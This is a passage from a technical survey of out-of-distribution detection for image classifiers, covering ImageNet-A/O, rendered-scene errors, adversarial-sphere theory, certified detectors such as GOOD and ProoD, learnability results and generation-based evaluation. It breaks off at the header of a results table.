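Under OpenOOD's label rule, every image in ImageNet-A is in-distribution (ID) because the classifier was trained on its class. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe the set as coming from a distribution unlike ImageNet's. They measured the gap with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the mean and covariance of the features that a fixed network computes for two sets of images. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between the validation set and ImageNet-A.

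Filtering would produce a gap even if the downloaded photographs had matched ImageNet perfectly. Suppose they follow a distribution p, and let E be the set of images that the filtering network gets wrong, with total probability μ(E). Keeping only the errors gives a new distribution q:

q(x) = p(x) / μ(E) if x is in E, and 0 otherwise

Every image in the filtered set could have come from p, so a detector that scores images individually has no basis for labeling any of them novel. The set as a whole clearly differs from a typical sample of p because it contains only errors. The likelihood ratio for novelty, q(x)/p(x), is 1/μ(E) for every error and 0 for everything else. The ideal "novelty" detector for such a set therefore detects the filtering network's errors, and a high score on ImageNet-A would be evidence of OMS detection.

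The actual photographs did not match ImageNet perfectly. They came from other websites, and ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups. Separating the effect of the new sources from the effect of the filter would require the distance between ImageNet and a random sample of the unfiltered downloads, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not report. At least one of the two networks recognised, or nearly recognised, 89% of the dragonfly downloads, which suggests that most of the downloads were not very strange.

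Little of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from the accidents of one training run, since a freshly trained ResNet-50 still got only 2.17%. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, got about 2%, which suggests that it shares many of ResNet-50's errors. If their errors were unrelated, DenseNet-121 should have done nearly as well on the filtered images as on ordinary ones. But the filter does make ResNet-50 look unusually bad, whereas filtering with a transformer would have favoured it. The filter removed every image that was easy for ResNet-50 and kept images that are easy for other designs, so some of the lead that transformers have on ImageNet-A comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues built it.

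### Detectors on filtered images

ImageNet-O was as hard for detectors as ImageNet-A was for classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which chance is 16.67% on this test. MSP scored 16.2% on ResNet-50, slightly worse than chance, and 24.8% on DeiT-base. Max-Logit did slightly worse than MSP on average across more than ten networks, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen the images to defeat MSP. This is probably because Max-Logit ranks novel images much as MSP does.

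For ImageNet-A, the relevant question is whether a score can separate the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. Shin and Kim measured this in 2026 for 20 detectors. MSP's 85.37% average on ViT-B/16 covers 77 test conditions, but 75 of those are artificial corruptions. The results for ImageNet-A alone are much lower:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.38% | 66.85% | 68.42% |
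| Energy | 51.65% | 53.88% | 61.42% |
| Nearest neighbours | 46.37% | 63.33% | 48.09% |
| Mahalanobis | 41.12% | 64.06% | 46.77% |
| fDBD | 55.18% | 67.71% | 69.92% |
| CANARY | 55.62% | 67.98% | 68.65% |

None of the 20 detectors reached an AUROC of 70% on any of these three networks. MSP does far better on the unusual styles of ImageNet-R, with an AUROC of 81% to 83% on all three. The poor results for ResNet-50 are partly due to the filter, which removed any image that the filtering networks gave 15% or more confidence in the right class. A newer ResNet-50 therefore probably gets its few correct answers by narrow margins, which makes them hard to separate from its errors using MSP.

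Shin and Kim also combined MSP with each of two measures of how unusual an image's features are. Comparing the features with those of training images in the predicted class improved on MSP alone for every network they tested. Comparing them with those of the whole training set helped less, and it made the result worse on ViT-B/16. An image can be typical of ImageNet as a whole but unusual for its predicted class.

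Zeng and colleagues studied the same problem with CLIP. Their figures are more mixed than their statement that every method suffered a severe drop on these images. With no tuning, the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 69.69% on ImageNet to 72.54% on ImageNet-A, but with their tuning method and 16 photographs per class, it fell from 83.07% to 77.38%.

The drop of under six points understates the effect on an operator. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, the tuned system accepted 67.65% of wrong answers on ImageNet and 74.38% on ImageNet-A. A larger share of answers is also wrong on ImageNet-A, where accuracy is about 51%, compared with about 72% on ImageNet. As a result, roughly 22% of accepted answers are wrong on ImageNet and 43% on ImageNet-A.

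Their ImageNet-O results are harder to interpret. The AURC figures imply that CLIP labelled more than a third of the test images correctly, but no image in ImageNet-O belongs to any of ImageNet's classes. They may have mixed in ordinary images or used different labels, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

### Errors inside a known range

One can always argue about whether a photograph belongs to the training distribution. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided this problem by generating all their images with computer graphics. They gave 3D models of objects in 11 categories the same plain material and background, then rendered each model 1,000 times to produce about half a million training images.

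Ten numbers describe the camera in each image: three each for its position, the point it looks at and which way is up, and one for its field of view. Each scene has one to four lights, and 11 numbers describe each light. Madan and colleagues drew all of these numbers from fixed ranges, such as 0.5 to 8 units for the camera distance. An image is in-distribution if its numbers lie within these ranges, so a perfect novelty detector should accept it.

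They then looked for errors close to images that a network had labelled correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, needs no gradients:

1. Start from the camera or lighting settings of the correctly labelled image.
2. Draw a batch of random variations on those settings, and render and classify each one.
3. Stop if the network gets any of them wrong.
4. Otherwise, find the variations that most reduced the network's confidence in the correct class, and centre the next batch on them.
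5. Give up after 15 rounds.

The table shows how often the search succeeded. Accuracy is for random new views of the training objects, and the camera change is a percentage of the full range.

| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Error found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% |
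| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% |

Even the two networks designed to tolerate image shifts failed about half the time when the camera moved. For ResNet-18, nearly 80% of random views were either misclassified before any search or very close to a view that was misclassified. Madan and colleagues found no region of camera positions or lighting where the errors clustered, so an operator could not avoid them by ruling out a few angles.

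The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from 20 starting images and ten repeats. For ResNet-18's camera result, the standard error is about 3 points if every repeat used new images and about 10 points if they all used the same 20. Madan and colleagues state that the search stays within the training ranges, but their printed algorithm does not check this. The camera movements were so small, though, that few images could have left those ranges unless the search started near an edge.

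They did not run any OOD detectors on the images. MSP might catch many of them, because the search stops at the first wrong label, where the network probably still gives two classes similar probabilities. An opponent could continue the search until the network predicted the wrong label with high confidence.

Madan and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet photographs, using a program that generates slightly different viewpoints from a single picture. They found errors by ResNet-18 and CLIP, but acknowledge that the generated images are only approximately in-distribution.

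### How a tiny error rate can be close to everything

ResNet-18 was wrong about a quarter of the time, so finding an error near most correct views is not very surprising. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018), better known by its earlier title, "Adversarial Spheres", showed that most correct inputs can have an error nearby even when errors are extremely rare.

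Their data are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere each point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then searched for errors by following the gradient and rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

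Every point on the inner sphere is equally likely under the training distribution, so no measure of novelty could distinguish the misclassified points from the rest.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. Let E be the part of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, p its accuracy there (at least 50%), and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions,

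d(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p) / √n)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The argument has two steps. First, a known result in geometry says that errors are furthest from the average point when they all sit together in a round cap at one pole. Second, in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface must reach down to a height of about 2.33/√n. Most points are near the equator and therefore near the cap.

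Leaving out the constant hidden in the O, as Gilmer and colleagues do when they plot the limit, gives these distances:

| Share of the sphere misclassified | 500 dimensions | 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.023 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained three kinds of network on different amounts of data, and all of the networks came close to the limit.

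A simpler network shows how a classifier can pass a random test and still be badly wrong. It learned one coefficient for each of the 500 directions, and it classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients fall within a certain range. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although most of its coefficients were outside the range. Errors in the coefficients average out on a random point, which has a small component in every direction, but not on a point that someone has pushed along the worst directions.

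The result depends on strong assumptions: points spread evenly over a sphere, many dimensions, and an error rate above zero. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned to separate the spheres without error. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a different method to build a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres that withstands attacks.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this kind of argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided that each class takes up enough of the space. Real photographs may not meet this condition. They vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie much further from typical images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had an average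 distance of only 1.3, so it could in principle become much more robust without becoming more accurate. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theorem a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

The theorem doesn't explain the errors on rendered scenes either. Madan and colleagues say their results support a similar geometric theory, in which most data lie close to the true boundaries between classes in high dimensions. Their best evidence is a separate experiment with two boxes of random points, where networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors near almost every point unless the training set was enormous. But a camera has only ten settings, and in Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the search stopped finding errors below 100 dimensions. A simpler explanation is that the image classifiers had high error rates to begin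 with, and the less accurate networks in the table were the easiest to fool.

### An opponent who changes no pixels

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) classifies attackers by what they can do. Some are given an image and may only modify it. Others may supply any realistic picture, or any picture with the content they need, such as a cat, where any cat will do. A perturbation budget describes only the first kind of attacker. An attacker who submits an unaltered photograph has made a change of size zero, which is within every budget. Robust accuracy at ε = 0 is ordinary accuracy, which is an average over images that no attacker chose.

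Suppose a share r of ordinary images are both mislabelled and accepted by the monitor. An opponent who tries N unrelated images finds at least one such error with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If r is 1%, an opponent who tries 100 images has a 63% chance of success, and one who tries 500 has a more than 99% chance. The opponent can test the images privately on a similar network, since the images that Hendrycks and colleagues selected with ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121. Success is harder if the opponent needs a particular wrong label, though some labels are easy to get. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 images per confusion partly because so many of the downloaded images were Persian cats mistaken for lynxes.

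Selection becomes expensive when errors are rare. At one error in 10 million, an opponent would need about 10 million random images on average. Arranging the scene can be much cheaper, as the search on the spheres shows. If R(θ) is the image that results from camera and lighting settings θ, this opponent looks for

the lowest s(R(θ)) among the settings θ that are physically possible and give a wrong label

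where s is the detector's score. The limit is on the scene, and the pixels may change by any amount. If the camera turns so slightly that the picture shifts by one pixel, a point on the edge of a dark object can go from black to white, a change of 255/255. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that shifts this small, which people can hardly see, still change the answers of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A defence tested at 8/255 has not been tested against them.

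*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, finds that research on detecting attacks, adversarial training and certified defences also deals mainly with pixel changes of limited size and takes too little account of natural variation. A physical attacker also faces limits. CMA-Search needs to render and classify many versions of a scene, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a real camera, and the network may correctly classify a view in the street that it misclassified in simulation.

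## Certified detectors and what their guarantees cover

When an attack on a detector fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no change to a given image within a given budget can move the detector's score past a stated value. A few research groups have built OOD detectors with such proofs, but the detectors' provable performance is far below their ordinary benchmark scores, and close to chance on near-OOD images.

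### Confidence far from the training data

An early theorem in this area concerns ReLU networks, which include most image classifiers and whose units compute max(0, t). In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network assigns a probability close to 1 to some class as its input moves far from the data in almost any direction.

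A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a simple formula, f(x) = Vx + a, in each. If an input x grows to αx with ever larger α, it eventually enters one last region and stays there. From then on the logits are

f(αx) = α · Vx + a

so each logit changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing one pulls ahead of the rest without limit. With two classes whose logits are 2α and 3α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, which is almost always true of a trained network.

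Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and cannot grow forever. It does show that ReLU networks do not automatically give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Other designs can avoid the problem. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored points, approach equal confidence in all classes far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can also prevent arbitrarily high confidence.

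For images, Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, a training method that adversarially perturbs noise images and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on them. ACET has no formal guarantee, and it targets inputs far from the training data, which an attacker working near that data doesn't need.

### Bounding a score by hand

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, a method for proving an upper limit on a classifier's confidence around an OOD image. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could give it and carries the ranges through the network. To find a unit's highest possible output, it uses the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight.

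Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The network has two hidden units and one output g, where a higher g means a more familiar image:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- g = 3 − 5h₁ − 4h₂

The unaltered image gives h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 1 and g = −2. Under attack, x₁ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anything from 0.3 to 0.5. So h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. Both have negative weights in g, so the bound uses their lowest values:

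g ≤ 3 − 5 × 0 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2

No attack within the budget can raise g above −0.2. The true maximum is −1, which g reaches when both pixels are 0.5. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, but h₁ = 0 requires x₂ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.8 requires x₂ = 0.3. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer, so the bounds are usually useless unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

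GOOD applies the method to every difference between two logits. If uₖₗ is the proven upper bound on fₖ − fₗ, then for every allowed change

confidence ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ)

Training lowers a version of this bound on a large collection of outliers while teaching the network to classify in-distribution images as usual. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way provably stays below 22.7% under every change of up to 0.01 (about 2.5/255) in the pixel values. Complete uncertainty across the ten classes would give a confidence of 10%.

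The training outliers for CIFAR-10 included some pictures of CIFAR-10 objects. Enforcing the guaranteed bound on those pictures made the network unsure about ordinary in-distribution images too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained GOOD₈₀, which enforces the bound on only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch, whereas GOOD₁₀₀ enforces it on all of them.

### A separate network for the proof

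GOOD restricts the classifier to fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, attempts to train it produced accuracies below 25%. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by dividing the work. Their system, ProoD, has an ordinary classifier and a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability p(i|x) that an image is ID. With K classes, the final probability of class y is

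p(y|x) = p(y|x, i) · p(i|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(i|x))

where p(y|x, i) comes from the classifier. The less familiar the image looks to the discriminator, the closer all the class probabilities move to 1/K. An attacker may fool the classifier completely and make p(y|x, i) equal to 1, but the confidence still obeys

max p(y|x + δ) ≤ ((K − 1)/K) · max p(i|x + δ) + 1/K

It is therefore enough to prove a bound on the discriminator's output. If g in the example above were that output, with p(i|x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), the bound g ≤ −0.2 would give p(i|x) ≤ 45%. With ten classes, the confidence could then be at most 50.5%.

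Meinke and colleagues then add a constant (3 for CIFAR-10) to g. This amounts to assuming that ID images are about 20 times as common as OOD ones, and it keeps the discriminator from lowering the confidence on ordinary images too much. But it also weakens the guarantee by raising the limit on confidence, from 50.5% to about 95% in the example.

ProoD also solves the problem Hein and colleagues found. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, like g in the example. Far from the data, the hidden units grow, so g falls without limit and the confidence approaches 1/K. The proof requires that at least one hidden unit keeps growing, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

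### Clean, attacked and guaranteed AUROC

Guaranteed AUROC replaces each OOD image's score with the most familiar score that the certificate leaves possible. If L(x) is a proven lower bound on s(x + δ) for every allowed δ, then

guaranteed AUROC = P(L(x) > s(x′))

where x is OOD and x′ is ID. The true worst case is at least this high and no higher than the AUROC under any actual attack. In the toy example from the first section, lowering every OOD score by 4.5 cut the AUROC from 88% to 44%. If a certificate proved that no attack could lower a score by more than 5.5, the guaranteed AUROC would be 32%, and the worst case would lie between 32% and 44%.

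The next table gives Meinke and colleagues' results with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The attacker may change only OOD images, by at most 0.01 per pixel value. Each cell lists the AUROC without an attack, the AUROC under attack, and the guaranteed AUROC.

| Detector | Label accuracy | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0 |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 78.3 / 21.7 / 0 | 94.4 / 24.1 / 0 |
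| GOOD₈₀ | 87.39% | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9 / 57.8 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 66.4 / 65.6 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |

For the first two detectors, a guaranteed value of 0 means only that nobody has proved a higher one. ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and nearly all its ability to detect unaltered outliers. Its guarantees are also tight. On CIFAR-100 images, its worst-case AUROC is between 46.1% and 46.8%.

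But 46% is worse than chance. Together, the certificate and the attack show that ProoD is weak on near-OOD images here, even at a budget less than a third of the usual 8/255. On house numbers, its worst case is only slightly above chance. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the guarantee is 17.3% for CIFAR-10 images and 19.7% for house numbers.

Performance is even worse at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 99.7% of attacked ones. For images of house numbers, the figures are 9.1% and 100%. The discriminator alone has only a very weak guarantee at this threshold. It accepts at most 87.5% of attacked CIFAR-100 images, compared with 83.9% of unaltered ones.

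Guarantees can be strong when the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. With house numbers as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% for GOOD₁₀₀ at a budget of 0.03, close to its 99.7% without an attack. With handwritten digits as the known data and letters as the unknown, the same method has an AUROC of 99.0% on unaltered letters but a guarantee of only 3.3% at a budget of 0.3, which makes the test much harder. The attack lowered the AUROC only to 53.8%, so the true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 3.3% and 53.8%.

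Certified results also reproduce better than attack results. Both papers tested the original GOOD₈₀ network on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at the same budget. The guaranteed AUROCs were 42.3% and 42.5%, but those under attack were 48.2% and 63.9%. The later attack evidently missed many changes that the earlier one had found. Meinke and colleagues found a similar problem in ATOM, whose developers had reported near-perfect robustness at 8/255. At a budget of only 0.01, an attack cut the AUROC of the original CIFAR-10 network to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 8.6% on house numbers.

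A certified detector is not necessarily more robust in practice than an uncertified one. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, ProoD has a guaranteed AUROC of 39.2% on CIFAR-100, and the best attack reduced its actual AUROC to 41.0%. ATD scored 64.1% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the OOD images at the same budget. ATD may well be the better defence, but 64.1% is only an upper bound on its AUROC under the strongest possible attack, and nobody has proved a useful lower bound.

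### Smoothing and diffusion

Interval bounds become too loose to use on most large networks. Randomised smoothing works with any network, because it only needs to run it many times. It averages the classifier's probabilities F over copies of the image with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. (ROSS also uses noisy copies, but without a certificate.) If the averaged classifier G gives its top class a probability p above ½, its label cannot change for any δ with

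‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit on ‖δ‖₂ lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. With σ = 0.12 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.154. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by one brightness level gives ‖δ‖₂ = 0.217, which is outside that radius.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so engineers estimate p from thousands of noisy copies and obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability, such as 99.9%. *RRISE* (2026) and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aim to reduce this computation for class labels. Ordinary classifiers also perform poorly on noisy inputs, so *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier.

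Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) brought both ideas to OOD detection in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that, within the radius above,

confidence of G at x + δ ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

The bound is correct but rarely informative. At p = 60% it limits the confidence to 80%, and it exceeds 100% once p reaches about 66%.

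Franco and colleagues use this upper bound to compute a guaranteed AUROC of 88.97% for CIFAR-10, but that figure does not limit what an attacker could do. They replace the scores of both ID and OOD images with the bound. Since the bound always rises with p, comparing two bounds ranks the images the same way as comparing their unattacked values of p. They also give a score of 0 to any image with p at or below ½, so an OOD image for which they have proved nothing counts as maximally unfamiliar.

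Their detector, DISTRO, also has a valid guarantee, which it inherits from ProoD. It keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds a diffusion model before the classifier. Averaged over their OOD sets at a budget of 0.01, the results for CIFAR-10 are:

| Detector | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | 98.72% | 64.22% | 59.56% |
| DISTRO | 98.72% | 83.24% | 59.53% |

The diffusion model raised the AUROC under attack by 19 points but did not change the guarantee. Some of the gain may be real protection. But Franco and colleagues note that the randomness in diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, so the attack may have missed input changes that would fool the detector.

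The order of the three values can also be used to check published results. In a second comparison, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 97.63% for ATOM but an AUROC of 62.79% under attack with the same budget. A guaranteed AUROC cannot be higher than the AUROC under an actual attack, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

### Outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only changes within its perturbation budget. ProoD's proof, for example, does not apply to a sticker on part of the image or a slight turn of the camera.

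ProoD's guarantee also covers only the neighbourhoods of particular images. A tester can compute the bound for any image, but the guaranteed AUROC is an average over a chosen test set. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the guaranteed AUROC ranges from 35.0% for random noise to 82.2% for cropped scenes. An attacker can start from an image outside these test sets. The operator can't compute the bound for the original image either, because the system receives only the altered version.

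ProoD's proof says nothing about altered ID images, so an attacker may still be able to make the system reject ordinary pictures. Meinke and colleagues left this side out deliberately, because robustness for ID images usually costs accuracy. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) covers both sides by using a network whose score can never change by more than the input does. If an attacker may move every image by a distance r, an OOD image and an ID image can approach each other by at most 2r in score, so the AUROC under attack is at least

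P(s(x) − s(x′) > 2r)

In the toy example with r = 1, this lowers the AUROC from 88% to a guaranteed 68%. Such restrictions on a network often reduce its detection performance. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports that, on tables of numbers, a certified version of its detector had a mean AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 90.8% for the unrestricted version.

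ProoD also repeats every mistake its classifier makes, because it never changes which class has the highest probability. Even a detector with a guaranteed AUROC of 100% would accept every in-distribution image that the classifier mislabels, like the perfect novelty detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated.

Some certificates concern wrong labels. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a system guaranteed to refuse every adversarial example within an ℓ₂ budget, though it also refuses some unaltered images. One way to get such a guarantee is to limit how fast the difference between any two logits can change. If the limit is M per unit of distance, an attack of length r can give a wrong class a lead of at most M · r over the previously leading class. A system that refuses every image whose top class leads the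 runner-up by M · r or less therefore catches every label that the attack changed. It can still accept an unaltered image that the classifier confidently gets wrong.

A guarantee may also cover a different property from the one an operator needs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests WARDEN, a detector that keeps learning while in use. Its certificates limit false alarms and the contamination of the examples it learns from. In the test, an attacker moved each outlier's features part of the way towards the nearest ID example. The certificates held at every attack strength, and the average false alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8%, but the share of outliers that WARDEN caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply security. An assurance claim based on a certificate has to state exactly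 which property the certificate bounds.

### Whether OOD detection is learnable at all

Every detector above depends on assumptions about what the unfamiliar data will look like. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024; extended from a 2022 conference paper) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper calls OOD detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only ID examples can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate, given enough examples, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. No algorithm can do this when the pairs are unrestricted.

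Suppose that ID inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that OOD inputs, which make up half of the test, are spread evenly over one of ten equal segments of that range. A detector that flagged exactly that segment would be wrong on only 5% of test inputs. But the training data are the same whichever segment it is, so a detector can't learn it from them. A rule that flags a share m of the range wrongly flags a share m of the ID inputs and, averaged over the ten possible segments, misses a share 1 − m of the OOD inputs. Its average error is therefore 50% for every m, and more training data will not help. An opponent who knows the rule can choose the segment where it misses the most OOD inputs.

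In this example the two kinds of input overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that learning can fail even without overlap if the algorithm chooses from a limited family of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, remove that limit and still find that no algorithm succeeds. Any finite sample leaves gaps that may contain either unseen ID data or OOD data, so flagging them can cause false alarms and accepting them can let outliers in. If a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α(1 − α). With 10% OOD inputs that is 9%, just below the 10% error from accepting every input.

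Learning becomes possible under stronger assumptions. The next table summarises Garov and Chaudhuri's results. In the middle column, some algorithm eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the unknown distribution. In the last column, engineers can fix that number in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable eventually | Learnable with a fixed number of examples |
|---|---|---|
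| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
| The regions are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | Yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex, and the ID data have a density | Yes | No |

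The second row is the theoretical version of far-OOD detection. Its algorithm accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. No OOD input can lie that close, and with enough training examples the accepted region covers nearly all ID data.

The same algorithm could resist attacks. Suppose an outlier is more than τ from every training example and an attacker can move it by at most r, where r is smaller than τ. It will still be more than τ − r from every training example, so a detector that accepts only inputs within τ − r of one will catch it. But photographs vary in so many ways that an ordinary new picture is seldom close, pixel by pixel, to any training picture, so covering them would take an enormous number of examples.

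Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a well-trained network's features may provide the required separation. They also cite ImageNet-O as a benchmark with separated data, which is a strange choice, since Hendrycks and colleagues selected its images because a classifier confidently mistook them for known classes. Even if unaltered images are well separated in feature space, an attack can close the gap, as Fort's did with his aeroplane image. A proof based on feature distances therefore also needs a limit on how far a pixel change can move the features.

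## Tests that search for outliers a detector accepts

A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a house number that someone has tilted or recoloured. A fixed test set rarely covers such changes well either, because it contains a limited number of pictures. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign system that should reject photographs of cats. The test set may lack cats with some combinations of eye colour and fur colour, and the detector may accept cats with the missing combinations.

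Evaluation-via-Generation (EvG) searches a space of unfamiliar images for the ones that the detector under test rates as most familiar. Madan and colleagues similarly searched through camera and lighting settings, but they were looking for known objects that a classifier mislabelled.

### How the search works

A generator g turns a short list of numbers z into an image g(z). Yoon and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known data, with house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA) as the unknown data. They built three kinds of search space:

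- **Affine:** five numbers rotate an existing outlier by up to 45°, shift it by up to 10 pixels in each direction, resize it and slant it.
- **Colour:** four numbers set the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of an existing outlier.
- **StyleGAN2:** 64 numbers control an image generator that Yoon and colleagues trained only on house numbers or only on faces.

They rely on the generator to keep every image an outlier. A tilted house number is still a house number, and a network that has learned only faces should produce only faces. With s as the detector's score, the search looks for

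min s(g(z)), taking the minimum over all allowed z.

The score usually has many local minima, where a simple downhill search would get stuck. Yoon and colleagues therefore draw samples from a distribution that favours low scores:

p(z) ∝ exp(−s(g(z)) / T)

They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs the detector's score but not its gradient:

1. Pick a random z and score the image g(z).
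2. Add a small random change to get z′, and score g(z′).
3. If the new score is lower, move to z′. If it is higher by an amount d, move there anyway with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise stay at z.
4. Repeat this for 2,000 steps and keep the image with the lowest score.

They set T to 1 and rescale the scores so that those of ID images have a standard deviation of 1. A step that raises the score by one standard deviation then has a 37% chance of going ahead, and one that raises it by three has a 5% chance. These occasional uphill steps let the search leave a local minimum. (The paper's appendix instead describes keeping the last image. If Yoon and colleagues did that, the true worst cases are worse than their results.)

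They ran 5,000 searches per test and computed the AUROC of the resulting images against CIFAR-10's test set. They also report MinRank, the number of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images that score lower than the most familiar-looking outlier. A perfect detector has a MinRank of 10,000.

### Near-perfect detectors after the search

Yoon and colleagues first tried EvG on three detectors known to accept blurry or single-coloured images, and it found such images. They then tested 11 detectors whose AUROCs on house numbers were above 90%. The table shows eight of them. The pixel attack allows changes of up to 0.01 and, like EvG, uses only the detector's score.

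| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Affine | Colour | StyleGAN2 | MinRank, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
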